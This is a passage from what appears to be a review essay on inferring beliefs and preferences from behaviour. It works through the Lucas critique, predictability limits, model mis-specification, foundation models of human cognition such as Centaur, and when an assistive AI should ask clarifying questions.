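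Even an observer that cares only about behaviour needs explanations if it intends to change anything. The best-known argument for this is the Lucas critique, from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of his day were good at short-term forecasts, but argued that they could provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy. The models described how people had behaved under the old policies, and people choose their behaviour partly according to what they expect the government to do.

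One of his examples is a consumer who spends a fixed share k of their *permanent income*, which is an average of the income they expect now and in the future, with later years counting for less:

permanent income = (1 − γ) Σ γⁱ E[income i years from now]

Here γ is again a discount factor, and the sum starts at i = 0, the present year. If income has both lasting and passing ups and downs, the consumer's best guide to future income is a weighted average of present and past income. A forecaster who studies this person for years will therefore find a reliable pattern:

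spending = k(1 − γ) y₀ + kγ(1 − ρ) Σ ρʲ yⱼ

where yⱼ is income j years ago and ρ sets how much weight older income gets.

With invented values of 0.8 for k, 0.9 for γ and 0.5 for ρ, the pattern implies that an extra £1,000 this year raises this year's spending by £440. If the government announces a permanent tax cut worth £1,000 a year, the consumer knows the money will last and spends £800 more straight away. If the government announces a single payment of £1,000 instead, the consumer spends only £80 more this year. The forecaster predicts £440 in both cases, because in the past the consumer could not tell which changes in income would last.

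The same problem arises with firms. A temporary tax credit for investment gives firms a reason to invest before it ends, but other economists had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms would expect it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one could have about four and a half times the estimated effect.

Forecasters in the 1970s regularly adjusted their models when recent errors all ran in one direction, which is partly why their forecasts were good. An AI helper that retrains every night could do the same. Its predictions would soon be accurate again after the pantry's owner joined a gym or the office staircase got a handrail, but it could not have predicted how the handrail would affect behaviour before it was installed.

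Lucas's critique depends on people noticing a change and understanding it. He thought that people usually adapt slowly, and that nobody could forecast how they would respond to a policy they did not understand. Economists have disputed how much such shifts in behaviour contributed to the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. If an AI helper makes one small change, the user's past behaviour may remain a fair guide for weeks.

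### What familiar behaviour implies about new situations

The Lucas critique shows that past behaviour can mislead an observer, but it does not give a general measure of how much the observer can still infer from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates this for agents that choose whichever action their *world model* (an internal account of what causes what) predicts will turn out best. The observer can see the agent's actions, their results and how good those results are, but not the world model.

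The central assumption is that the agent is *grounded* in its environment, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of every action available there. It can still be wrong about other environments, because different world models can make all the same predictions in one environment and different predictions in another.

The observer then asks what the agent would do in the new environment. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action because some other action is better under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions except one.

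The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen:

| Patients | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
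| Patients on the second drug, under the first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an agent with the second would choose A. Both would have chosen B for every original patient, so those choices could not reveal which model an agent has.

Of the original patients, 40% already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B worked for all of them and A for half, so this group contributes 20 percentage points to B's lead across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, so they could add up to 60 points to the lead or take up to 60 away. As far as the agent knows, B could therefore be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

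If 80% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, those patients would have given B a 40-point lead. The other 20% could have reduced that lead by at most 20 points, so the observer could have ruled out A. In general, behaviour is more informative about a new situation if its conditions were already common in the old one.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't rule anything out if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, but some beliefs remain hidden however much behaviour the observer sees. For example, an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, in the sense that the same person would have done better or worse as a member of another group.

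Although the paper is about AI systems, its proofs apply to anything that behaves as if it had a world model and acted on it. But several of their assumptions are too strong for people. The woman who has never noticed the staircase is not grounded, because she has no correct belief about what would happen if she walked round the corner. The proofs also require data on the results of every action, and she has only ever taken the ramp. Finally, they assume that the observer can see how good each result is for the agent, which is one of the things a helper is trying to find out.

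The negative results therefore apply to people at least as strongly, since dropping an assumption can only increase the number of world models that fit. The positive results are weaker for people. Bellot and colleagues show that if an agent's beliefs can differ slightly from reality, the range in the medical example widens to between 55 points worse and 88 points better. If the agent notices differences between options only above some margin, the observer can rule out an action only when another is better by more than that margin.

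The calculation treats every world model that fits the behaviour as a real possibility, but an observer of people can use its prior to narrow the range. For example, a helper can almost rule out a model in which the woman believes that stairs are safe only on Tuesdays.

### Right predictions, wrong tastes

In the medical example, the observer at least knew what the agent was trying to achieve. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* considers an observer that has to infer what a person wants and leaves something out of its model. For example, consumers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. A model of their choices can predict well and still be wrong about their tastes.

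Suppose a woman buys iced coffee on 90% of warm days and hot coffee on 90% of cold ones. Her helper knows the month but not the temperature. Where she lives, 90% of summer days are warm, so in summer she buys iced coffee 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Only 10% of winter days are warm, so in winter she buys it 18% of the time. The helper learns these figures and guesses her order correctly on 82% of days. It could reach 90% if it knew the temperature.

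The helper's account of her tastes wrongly attributes her choices to the month instead of the weather, and it understates the strength of her preferences. With a softmax choice and β = 1, the helper concludes that iced coffee is worth 1.5 points more to her than hot coffee in summer, but the true difference is 2.2 points on warm days and −2.2 on cold ones. If she flies to Melbourne in July, when it is winter there and nine days in ten are cold, the helper will expect her to choose iced coffee 82% of the time, but she will choose it only 18% of the time.

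More orders from the same town would not correct either error. Steinhardt distinguishes these errors from *overfitting*, in which a model mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. He also warns against trusting a quantity because of its name. A term labelled "the utility function" may not represent what the consumer wants, and the consumer's preferences may not take the form of a utility function.

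One reader of the post replied that a capable enough learner would notice the poor fit and try other models until it found a good one. This would sometimes work. The woman's hot coffees in summer would cluster in cold spells, so an observer that looked for clusters could guess that its model was missing something. But the observer has to look at more than its success rate, and some omissions leave no pattern in its data.

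Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by whether it supports good predictions in many situations that could have occurred, as well as in those that did. For example, a taste for iced coffee "in July" fails this test because July is winter in Melbourne, while a taste for it "when it is warm" passes. Nobody can observe most of these situations, so he offers the test as a goal and does not claim to know how to train a model to meet it.

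### The case for prediction

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists have concentrated on explaining behaviour for so long that the field has many intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict it.

One reason is that researchers tend to report how well a model fits the data they used to build it. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a study with 50 people and 20 unrelated measurements, each correlated at only 0.1 with the outcome. On average, the fitted model will seem to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but it will account for only 2% in new people. Flexible analysis makes the problem worse. They cite a demonstration that a few ordinary-looking choices, such as which of two outcomes to report, can raise the false-positive rate above 60%.

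*Putting Psychology to the Test* (2021) adds that psychologists get too little feedback when they are wrong. When engineers get their calculations wrong, bridges fall down, but a psychologist can misunderstand a standard statistical test for an entire career without visible consequences. Having to predict new behaviour would provide some of that feedback.

A more extreme view is that an explanation is worthless if it predicts nothing new. This view makes good sense for a helper. When the woman ignores the new handrail, the helper can explain this by deciding that she never cared about falling, but it could have explained her using the handrail just as easily by deciding that she did. If the helper had to predict what she would do before the handrail went up, it would find out whether it understood her. Yarkoni and Westfall hold a more moderate view. They accept explanation as a goal of science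 and expect that more attention to prediction will eventually lead to better explanations.

But the statistics that support their case also show why an observer should not treat its best predictor as an explanation. As they point out, a psychologically implausible model can predict better than one closer to the truth. A realistic model usually has more quantities to estimate, and with little data, errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than a cruder model's simplifications do.

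In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) describes the mistake researchers make when they build a model to predict well and then read it as an account of causes, without considering what they gave up to improve prediction. For example, common methods improve prediction by shrinking small effects to zero, so a model may include few causes because of the method, even when the behaviour has many.

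A variable may predict well just because it is easy to measure. Suppose a man takes the ramp whenever his knee hurts. His diary records the pain correctly on 70% of days, but damp weather coincides with the pain on 85%. An observer looking for the best single predictor would choose the weather, even though a painkiller would get him to take the stairs and drying the air would not.

### Which models work elsewhere

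*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a comparison of economic models and flexible machine learning programs that predict how much people will pay for a gamble. The machine learning programs did better when the training and test data came from the same source, but the economic models did better when researchers trained the models on one set of data and tested them on another. The economic models' advantage appeared specifically when the new data involved different gambles, which required the models to extrapolate.

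This is direct evidence, though from a narrow area, that a model with some theory in it can be more useful in unfamiliar situations even if it is less accurate in familiar ones. Liang cites a similar result for policies that pay families who meet certain conditions, but says more studies are needed to find out how widely the pattern holds.

A theory can also fit behaviour well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Researchers measured this flexibility for a version of prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. They generated random patterns of behaviour and checked how closely the theory could match them. On a scale where 0 means it can match any pattern and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline, the theory scored 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes. Its good fit to real choices between such gambles is therefore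 weak evidence that people think as it describes. An observer could run the same check on its model of a person by testing how well the model could have fitted behaviour the person never showed.

Prediction and explanation can also help each other. In one project that Liang describes, researchers studied simple games in which two players choose at the same time. A standard theory assumes that each player picks the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random. A machine learning program predicted people's choices better, which showed that the theory was missing something. The researchers looked at the games that only the program predicted correctly and saw that people were avoiding risk. When they added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the program and continued to do well on new games.

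*Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) likewise argues that accurate predictions and understandable accounts complement each other, and that researchers should look for both when they evaluate an explanation. A 2021 follow-up, *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, sorts research by how far it estimates causes and how far it tests predictions. It recommends more work that does both, which it calls *integrative modelling*. According to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, such work was still rare when the paper came out. For the woman on the ramp, integrative modelling would mean writing down what each explanation predicts about the handrail, putting the handrail up and seeing which prediction comes true.

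### Is explanation just prediction over a wider range?

If a good explanation predicts what happens when things change, perhaps it is just a prediction that covers more situations. Every entry in the table about the ramp is a prediction, and Steinhardt's test for latent variables tests predictions. This view seems mostly right as an account of what people will do. An observer that could correctly fill in every possible column of the table would know everything about the causes of her behaviour that could make a difference to it.

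In practice, no observer can check its predictions in every situation, so it needs a reason to trust them in the situations it has not checked. Knowing what causes a person's behaviour gives it one, because a cause such as an inability to climb will still affect what she does in a different building.

The view has more trouble with judgments about what is good for someone. Ludwig and colleagues write the gap between what a person does and what would be best for them as

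ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

where X describes the person and their circumstances, D is the decision they make, and D* is the one they would make if they had all the information available at the time, understood it and thought carefully. Economists who trust people's choices assume that ε is zero or close to it. Those who "nudge" people, for instance by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out, assume that most people err in the same direction. Recommendation software assumes that errors average out to zero among similar people and choices.

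None of these assumptions follows from the behaviour. Automatic enrolment increases pension savings, but it leaves people with less money for other things. Ludwig and colleagues imagine someone who saves more and visits their ageing parents less. Accurate records could show how many visits the person gave up, but not how much the person valued them.

Prediction alone can't settle what D* is, even though D* is what the person *would* choose under certain conditions, because someone has to decide which conditions count. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that the pantry's owner will choose two small bags of Doritos when planning the week on Sunday, a large bag on Friday night, none after talking to a doctor and several after a cheerful evening with friends. All four forecasts are correct, but they don't determine which choice the pantry should respect.

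Kleinberg and colleagues favour the more deliberate choice, and most people would probably agree with them about Doritos. But they acknowledge that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, especially in familiar situations, and that nobody can measure a person's true preferences. Favouring deliberation is therefore a normative assumption, like those that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must make to infer preferences at all.

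Ludwig and colleagues suggest a partial test, which is to present the same decision in different ways and see whether the person changes their mind. A choice that stays the same is more likely to be a considered one. They call the test imperfect, and the ramp example shows one reason why. A woman who walks the same route without thinking may stick to it however the helper describes the alternatives, while a woman who has thought hard about her route may switch when she hears a good argument. The helper could ask each woman whether she is happy with her route, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give her answer if her behaviour continues to contradict it.

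## Can a very good predictor do without a model of the mind?

Some of the most accurate predictors of behaviour learn from examples what people or other agents tend to do next, without starting from a list of beliefs, desires or limits. A program trained this way may have learned something equivalent to a belief, because tracking beliefs helps it predict. Or it may rely on patterns that hold only in the situations it has seen, and we can't tell which from its success rate in those situations.

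### Learning to predict by watching

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained an early system of this kind, ToMnet, on simulated characters in small grid mazes. In most of the experiments, each character had a favourite among four coloured objects. ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every move, but not what the character wanted or could see. One part of the network summarised the character's behaviour in earlier mazes, and another summarised its moves so far in the current one. A third part used both summaries to predict the character's next move, the object it would eventually take and the squares it would visit.

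In one experiment, walking carried a heavy penalty for a fifth of the characters, so they generally took whatever was closest. After a character made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the character had taken the nearest object instead, ToMnet predicted that it would choose a nearby object again. Five-year-olds reasoned similarly about the puppets and the crackers, but nobody had given ToMnet a formula for rewards and penalties.

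The test of false beliefs was a maze version of the Sally-Anne test, in which someone leaves an object in one place and another person moves it unseen. A character saw its favourite blue object, but had to visit a different square before coming back for it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The character could see only two squares in each direction, so it noticed nearby swaps and gave up on the old location, but missed distant ones and went back to where the blue object had been. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted both kinds of behaviour, even when its training had included no swaps.

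Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents. But a cruder rule, that distant changes don't affect a character's next move, would give much the same predictions. ToMnet never learned exactly where a character's view ended, which perhaps fits the cruder rule better than a model of beliefs. One could test this by sending the character a message that the objects had moved. An observer that represented beliefs would expect the character to change course after reading it, however far away the objects were.

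In an extended version, ToMnet also predicted what the characters believed about each object's location. It learned this from the characters' reports of their beliefs, which the simulation supplied at every step. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that people probably reveal far less about their beliefs.

### Ten million human choices

ToMnet's training used no data from people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, and called the resulting model Centaur.

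Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, such as prospect theory and models of learning from reward. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model for comparison. It also did well in experiments outside the collection. The table shows the published scores converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the person's choice.

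| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story about magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among three options for rewards | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Psych-101 contained tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model handled the third option poorly and did little better than guessing. Centaur's result on logical reasoning is less impressive. The questions came from a law school entrance exam, and guessing would score 20% if they had the exam's usual five answer choices.

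Centaur's predictions also seem to be specific to people. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of people's responses, but only 35% of those from an artificial agent whose responses had matching statistics.

### Which parts of the text matter

Much of the later debate is about which information Centaur uses. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that a large part of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but underperformed on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

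Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they left only the choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, Centaur continued to predict the participants' actual choices and again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.

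Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur does not understand instructions. But the order to choose J is a weaker test than it seems, because the rest of the text still described a participant who often chose something else. Anyone predicting that participant's choices should conclude that the order had no effect. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must use more than the sequence of choices.

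A predictor can still do well with only a sequence of past behaviour. A record of the mornings when the woman took the ramp predicts tomorrow's choice almost perfectly, without any description of the building.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on their own models, trained on Psych-101. Across about 30 experiments, they kept the layout of the text and the person's choices but replaced what the person saw and the result of each choice with placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the trials made a difference in a task where earlier responses determined their order, but not in a task with independent trials.

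So choice history alone cannot account for these models' predictions. The 75.7% figure may exaggerate how much the models rely on content, because worse-than-chance predictions suggest that the strange text pushed them towards wrong answers as well as removing information. The same caution applies to Liu and Ding's alterations.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size made little difference on familiar experiments. Their eight main models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, typically assigned a probability of 58% to 60% to the choices people made. On 18 experiments from outside the collection, the range was 36% to 45%, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models they trained beat an ordinary language model on these experiments. Much of what the smaller models had learned about behaviour evidently did not carry over.

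### Predicting a choice or simulating a person

In most of these tests, the model is given a person's real choices so far and predicts only the next one. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 20 times. Machine A pays better for the first ten turns and machine B for the last ten, and the person switches from A to B after the tenth turn. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" is right on 18 of the last 19 choices. But if the rule generates every choice after the first, it chooses A all 20 times.

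*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a gap of this kind. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, it struggled to reproduce how people switch after the rewards change. It also had trouble with the *horizon effect*, people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left, although the experiment that measures it was in Centaur's training data. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same kind of experiment and found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. Both findings could be right, since a simulated player can explore a normal amount overall but at the wrong times.

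Other critics looked for ordinary human limits in Centaur. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In a news story for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thought, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. A helper that relied on a simulation with perfect recall could fail to remind someone of a long door code they had forgotten.

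Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice was a better predictor of people's response times than the uncertainty of Llama or the cognitive models. This result reflects how hard people find each choice, which a model can learn without being slow or forgetful itself.

Other objections would apply even if the simulation were perfect. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mental mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that researchers who compared only outputs would count a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160. The paper adds that this view is compatible with admiring how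 well Centaur performs that task.

These objections matter more to a psychologist who wants a theory than to a helper. A helper could work well with a program that continues stories, provided the continuations stayed accurate after the helper had changed something.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the wider programme, because they tested only four tasks.

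*AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, published by Helmholtz Munich, where the Centaur team works, presents Centaur as a model that both explains and predicts. The original paper proposes, more modestly, that Centaur can guide the search for theories. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which researchers keep refining a readable model of a task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. Oh and Gobet would use their models similarly, to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable. They say plainly that such models explain nothing about how a person makes a choice.

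### People as short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, try to predict people with computer programs short enough to read. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Someone who watches a pedestrian do this does not need to infer where the pedestrian is going, and the pedestrian may not be planning anything either. Their method, ROTE, has four steps:

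1. A language model reads a record of what someone saw and did, and writes many short programs that could have produced it.
2. Each program names one action for every situation. The observer gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, to allow for slips.
3. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each program is, and can replace unlikely programs with new ones.
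4. The most probable programs predict the next action, with more weight for the more probable ones.

A man uses the ramp only when the stairs are wet. An observer considers two programs that might predict his choices, "always take the ramp" and "if it is wet, take the ramp, otherwise take the stairs". The observer gives them equal priors and sets ε, the chance that the man departs from the program on any given day, at 0.1. The man takes the stairs on a dry day, the ramp on a wet day and the stairs on another dry day. The first program gives this record a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the second gives it 0.9³ = 0.729, so the observer can now assign the second program a probability of 99% without modelling what the man wants.

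Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where characters patrol the walls or move coloured blocks. They compared it with AutoToM, the system that chooses which mental states to include, and with a language model that predicted actions directly. The table gives each method's best accuracy at predicting several actions in a row.

| Method | Scripted characters | People |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
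| Language model alone | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |

ROTE also predicted people's next actions about as well as human observers did. In another test, it was given 20 steps of a scripted character's behaviour and then reused the same programs to predict the character's moves in a new layout. Its accuracy fell but was still higher than that of every other method compared.

The results support critics of rational planning less strongly than the table suggests. The ten people whose moves ROTE predicted were acting out scripts the researchers had given them, which favours a method that looks for scripts. AutoToM ran on much smaller language models than GPT-4o and scored exactly zero with two of the three, probably because it wasn't working at all. Human observers were much better than ROTE at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When simulated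 robots did household chores with part of the scene hidden, programs written as strict scripts did much worse than open-ended code. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such situations better.

They also suggest that inferring a program may amount to inferring beliefs, if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways. But a short program can leave out most of the disposition. If someone fits non-slip strips to the stairs, the program "if it is wet, take the ramp" still predicts that the man will take the ramp, but an observer who knew he was afraid of slipping would expect him to try the stairs.

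### Questions about beliefs, and what to do about them

A language model with no separate component for beliefs can also answer questions about what people believe. Gelpí and colleagues review early tests of this ability. Scores rose quickly as new models came out, but in 2023 researchers found that small changes to a test story could greatly reduce them. Other researchers found that year that models struggled to choose an action based on what somebody knew.

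A model may be able to tell what someone believes without being able to use that to decide how to help. In an invented example, Alice and Bob share an office, and only Alice has read that the lift is broken. A model might correctly answer that Bob doesn't know. But if it can warn only one of them, it also has to recognise that the warning is more useful to Bob, and that it is no use to him if he is working from home, neither of which is tested by a question about his belief.

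The results of those studies are a reason to test both abilities, but the models are long out of date, so the results don't show what models can do in late 2026. PIP-ToM's high score on questions about a simulated flat doesn't settle the question either, because that system adds its own record of what each character has seen.

More reasoning in words didn't always help GPT-4o. In the restaurant task, Gelpí and colleagues also tried two methods that prompt a model to reason step by step or reflect on its answers. With both, GPT-4o became more confident that the diner liked Chinese food best, although he ate it only after finding the Japanese restaurant closed.

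### A simulated user that researchers can edit

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. It simulates a computer user with the language model GPT-5.4, but divides the work among separate modules for perception, memory, intentions and action. The modules share a memory, an interpretation of the current situation, and a list of traits and temporary states, such as carefulness and frustration. Most modules receive only what the simulated user has noticed on the screen, not the full screen.

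Researchers can therefore change one assumption and follow its effects. With an empty memory, the simulated user opened a file manager only after six inputs, because it clicked the wrong icons first. When the researchers added knowledge of the icons to its memory, it succeeded on the first click. When a report wouldn't open, it tried again if its initial frustration was low and asked for help if it was high. When the researchers altered the colours to imitate colour blindness, it could not tell a green label from a red one, so it clicked a button to show the labels in words.

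These demonstrations establish that an edit changes the simulation, but not that a frustrated person would ask for help at the same point. Each condition also had only one recorded run. The comparisons with real users are more informative:

| Test | COGENT | GPT-5.4 told to act as a user |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the person's exact next action | 59.8% | 53.7% |
| Distance from people's sequences of actions (lower is better) | 0.511 | 0.612 |

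In the second test, however, a majority vote among five answers from GPT-5.4 scored 0.532, which was not significantly different from COGENT's score. This baseline used about as much computation as COGENT but had no separate modules. When Chi and colleagues reduced the memory to a single step in the first test, accuracy did not detectably change. The explicit memory may therefore contribute little to better predictions, though it makes the simulation easier to inspect.

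They also compared the simulated user's states with what 42 people reported about themselves. COGENT largely reproduced which states tend to go together, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but not how those states affect behaviour. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated user tended, if anything, to switch more. Similarly, a model can correctly report that Bob is unaware of the broken lift and then warn Alice.

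### How to tell whether a predictor has learned the constructs

A predictor can often do without a model of the mind when the behaviour is routine, the situation resembles its training data and the helper doesn't intend to change anything. For example, it can forecast that a woman will arrive by the ramp at nine, so that somebody can clear the ice by half past eight. It needs something closer to a latent construct when it has to apply what it learned about a person to a different task.

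In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested this with 591 people. Psych-101 does not link the same person's choices across experiments, so they had each participant do tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. They then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The table gives the typical probability of the correct choice when the two tasks came from different categories.

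| Task to predict | Cross-Centaur | Centaur | Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Risks and delays | 48.7% | 44.8% | 48.0% |
| Finding patterns | 44.5% | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Dealing with others | 31.3% | 30.0% | 30.7% |

Centaur did worse than the ordinary language model on three of the four kinds of task, so millions of choices by unconnected people had taught it little about what stays the same in one person. Cross-Centaur did best throughout, but mostly by small margins. Asano and colleagues found that its gains depended on having the right person's earlier choices, which suggests it had learned something about individuals. It is also possible that people have few habits of choice that carry over from slot machines to sharing money.

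Predicting the effects of interventions is a harder test. Centaur has an advantage here over a program trained on shopping records because its training data come from experiments in which psychologists decided what each participant saw, so the data include the effects of many deliberate changes. But those experiments may not include anything similar to a given real-world intervention, such as putting a handrail on an office staircase.

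A latent construct should affect many predictions at once. Suppose a predictor has only seen a woman take the ramp, and is then told that she has a bad knee. If it has learned to represent anything like her physical capacity, its forecasts should change for an icy morning, a broken lift and a meeting two floors up, but not for what she orders at lunch. If only its forecast for the staircase changes, it has learned something about staircases rather than about her capacity.

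Asano and colleagues could read people's general tendencies from Cross-Centaur's internal activity. The information is therefore present, but the model may not use it to make predictions. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the activity that seems to represent, say, a taste for risk, as Chi and colleagues alter a memory, and checking whether the model then predicts bolder choices in every task that involves risk.

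## How should a cooperative agent use what it has inferred?

A cooperative agent should do whatever has the highest expected value to the person, averaged over the explanations of their behaviour that are still possible. If h is something the helper could do, including nothing, the rule is

h* = arg max over h of Σ P(θ|x) Σ P(a|h, θ) U(h, a; θ)

The first sum runs over the hypotheses θ about the person, weighted by the posterior. The second runs over the actions a that a person like that might take in response to the help, weighted by their probabilities under the forward model. U(h, a; θ) is the value the result would have for that person, minus the burden of the help.

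Suppose Janice's coffee is back on the high shelf, and a helper could move it down at a disutility of 0.5. If she prefers tea, or doesn't mind climbing, she gets her favourite drink either way, so the move gains her nothing. If she prefers coffee and dislikes climbing, she would otherwise settle for tea, so the move gains her 1. Her expected gain is therefore the probability, under the earlier tea-and-coffee posterior, that she prefers coffee and dislikes climbing.

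| When the helper decides | Probability that she prefers coffee and finds climbing costly | Expected gain minus the price |
|---|---|---|
| After the first day | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| After the later choice | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The helper should leave the jar alone after the first day and move it after the later choice. A helper that kept only the most probable hypothesis would make the same two decisions at this penalty for moving the jar. If the penalty were 0.8, it would wrongly move the jar after the later choice, with an expected loss of 0.1, because it would treat a gain of 1 as certain.

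These figures assume that Janice always takes the better option. If she follows a softmax rule with β = 2, the expected gains before subtracting the price are 0.27 and 0.69. These gains are slightly lower because the high shelf stops a tea drinker who hates climbing from taking coffee by mistake. Her response matters more when help changes her habits, so a helper also has to predict how people will adapt to its help.

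### Asking first

The helper could also ask Janice whether she would drink coffee if it were lower down. After the first day, its best option without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If it asks and she answers accurately, there is a 31% chance that it moves the jar for a net gain of 0.5, so the answer is worth 0.15. After the later choice, moving the jar without asking is worth 0.20 and asking first is worth 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the answer is again worth 0.15. If being asked is worth −0.05 to her because of the time and annoyance, the helper should ask whenever the probability that she would drink it is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise act on its best guess.

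This quantity is the *value of information*. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an assistant built on a language model should ask what a user means. A common alternative is to keep asking until the assistant is confident enough, but that can waste questions. For example, Janice may be equally likely to prefer Assam or Darjeeling, so her answer would remove a lot of uncertainty, but it wouldn't affect what the helper should do about the coffee.

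In the REVOIR system, the language model suggests several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates how a user who meant each one would answer a question, and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

An assistant has less reason to ask before acting if the user can correct its mistakes. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question or make a correction subtracts 0.1. If the first response is final, as when deleting files permanently, acting at once is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the response, acting at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should go ahead.

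Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For new users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test with a small language model, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct its answers. More reasoning did not give GPT-5.4-mini the same benefit. It asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking what the user meant.

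All the users were simulated. Human checkers agreed with the question-answering simulator's decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but real users may give vaguer answers or lose patience sooner. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

### People who know they are teaching

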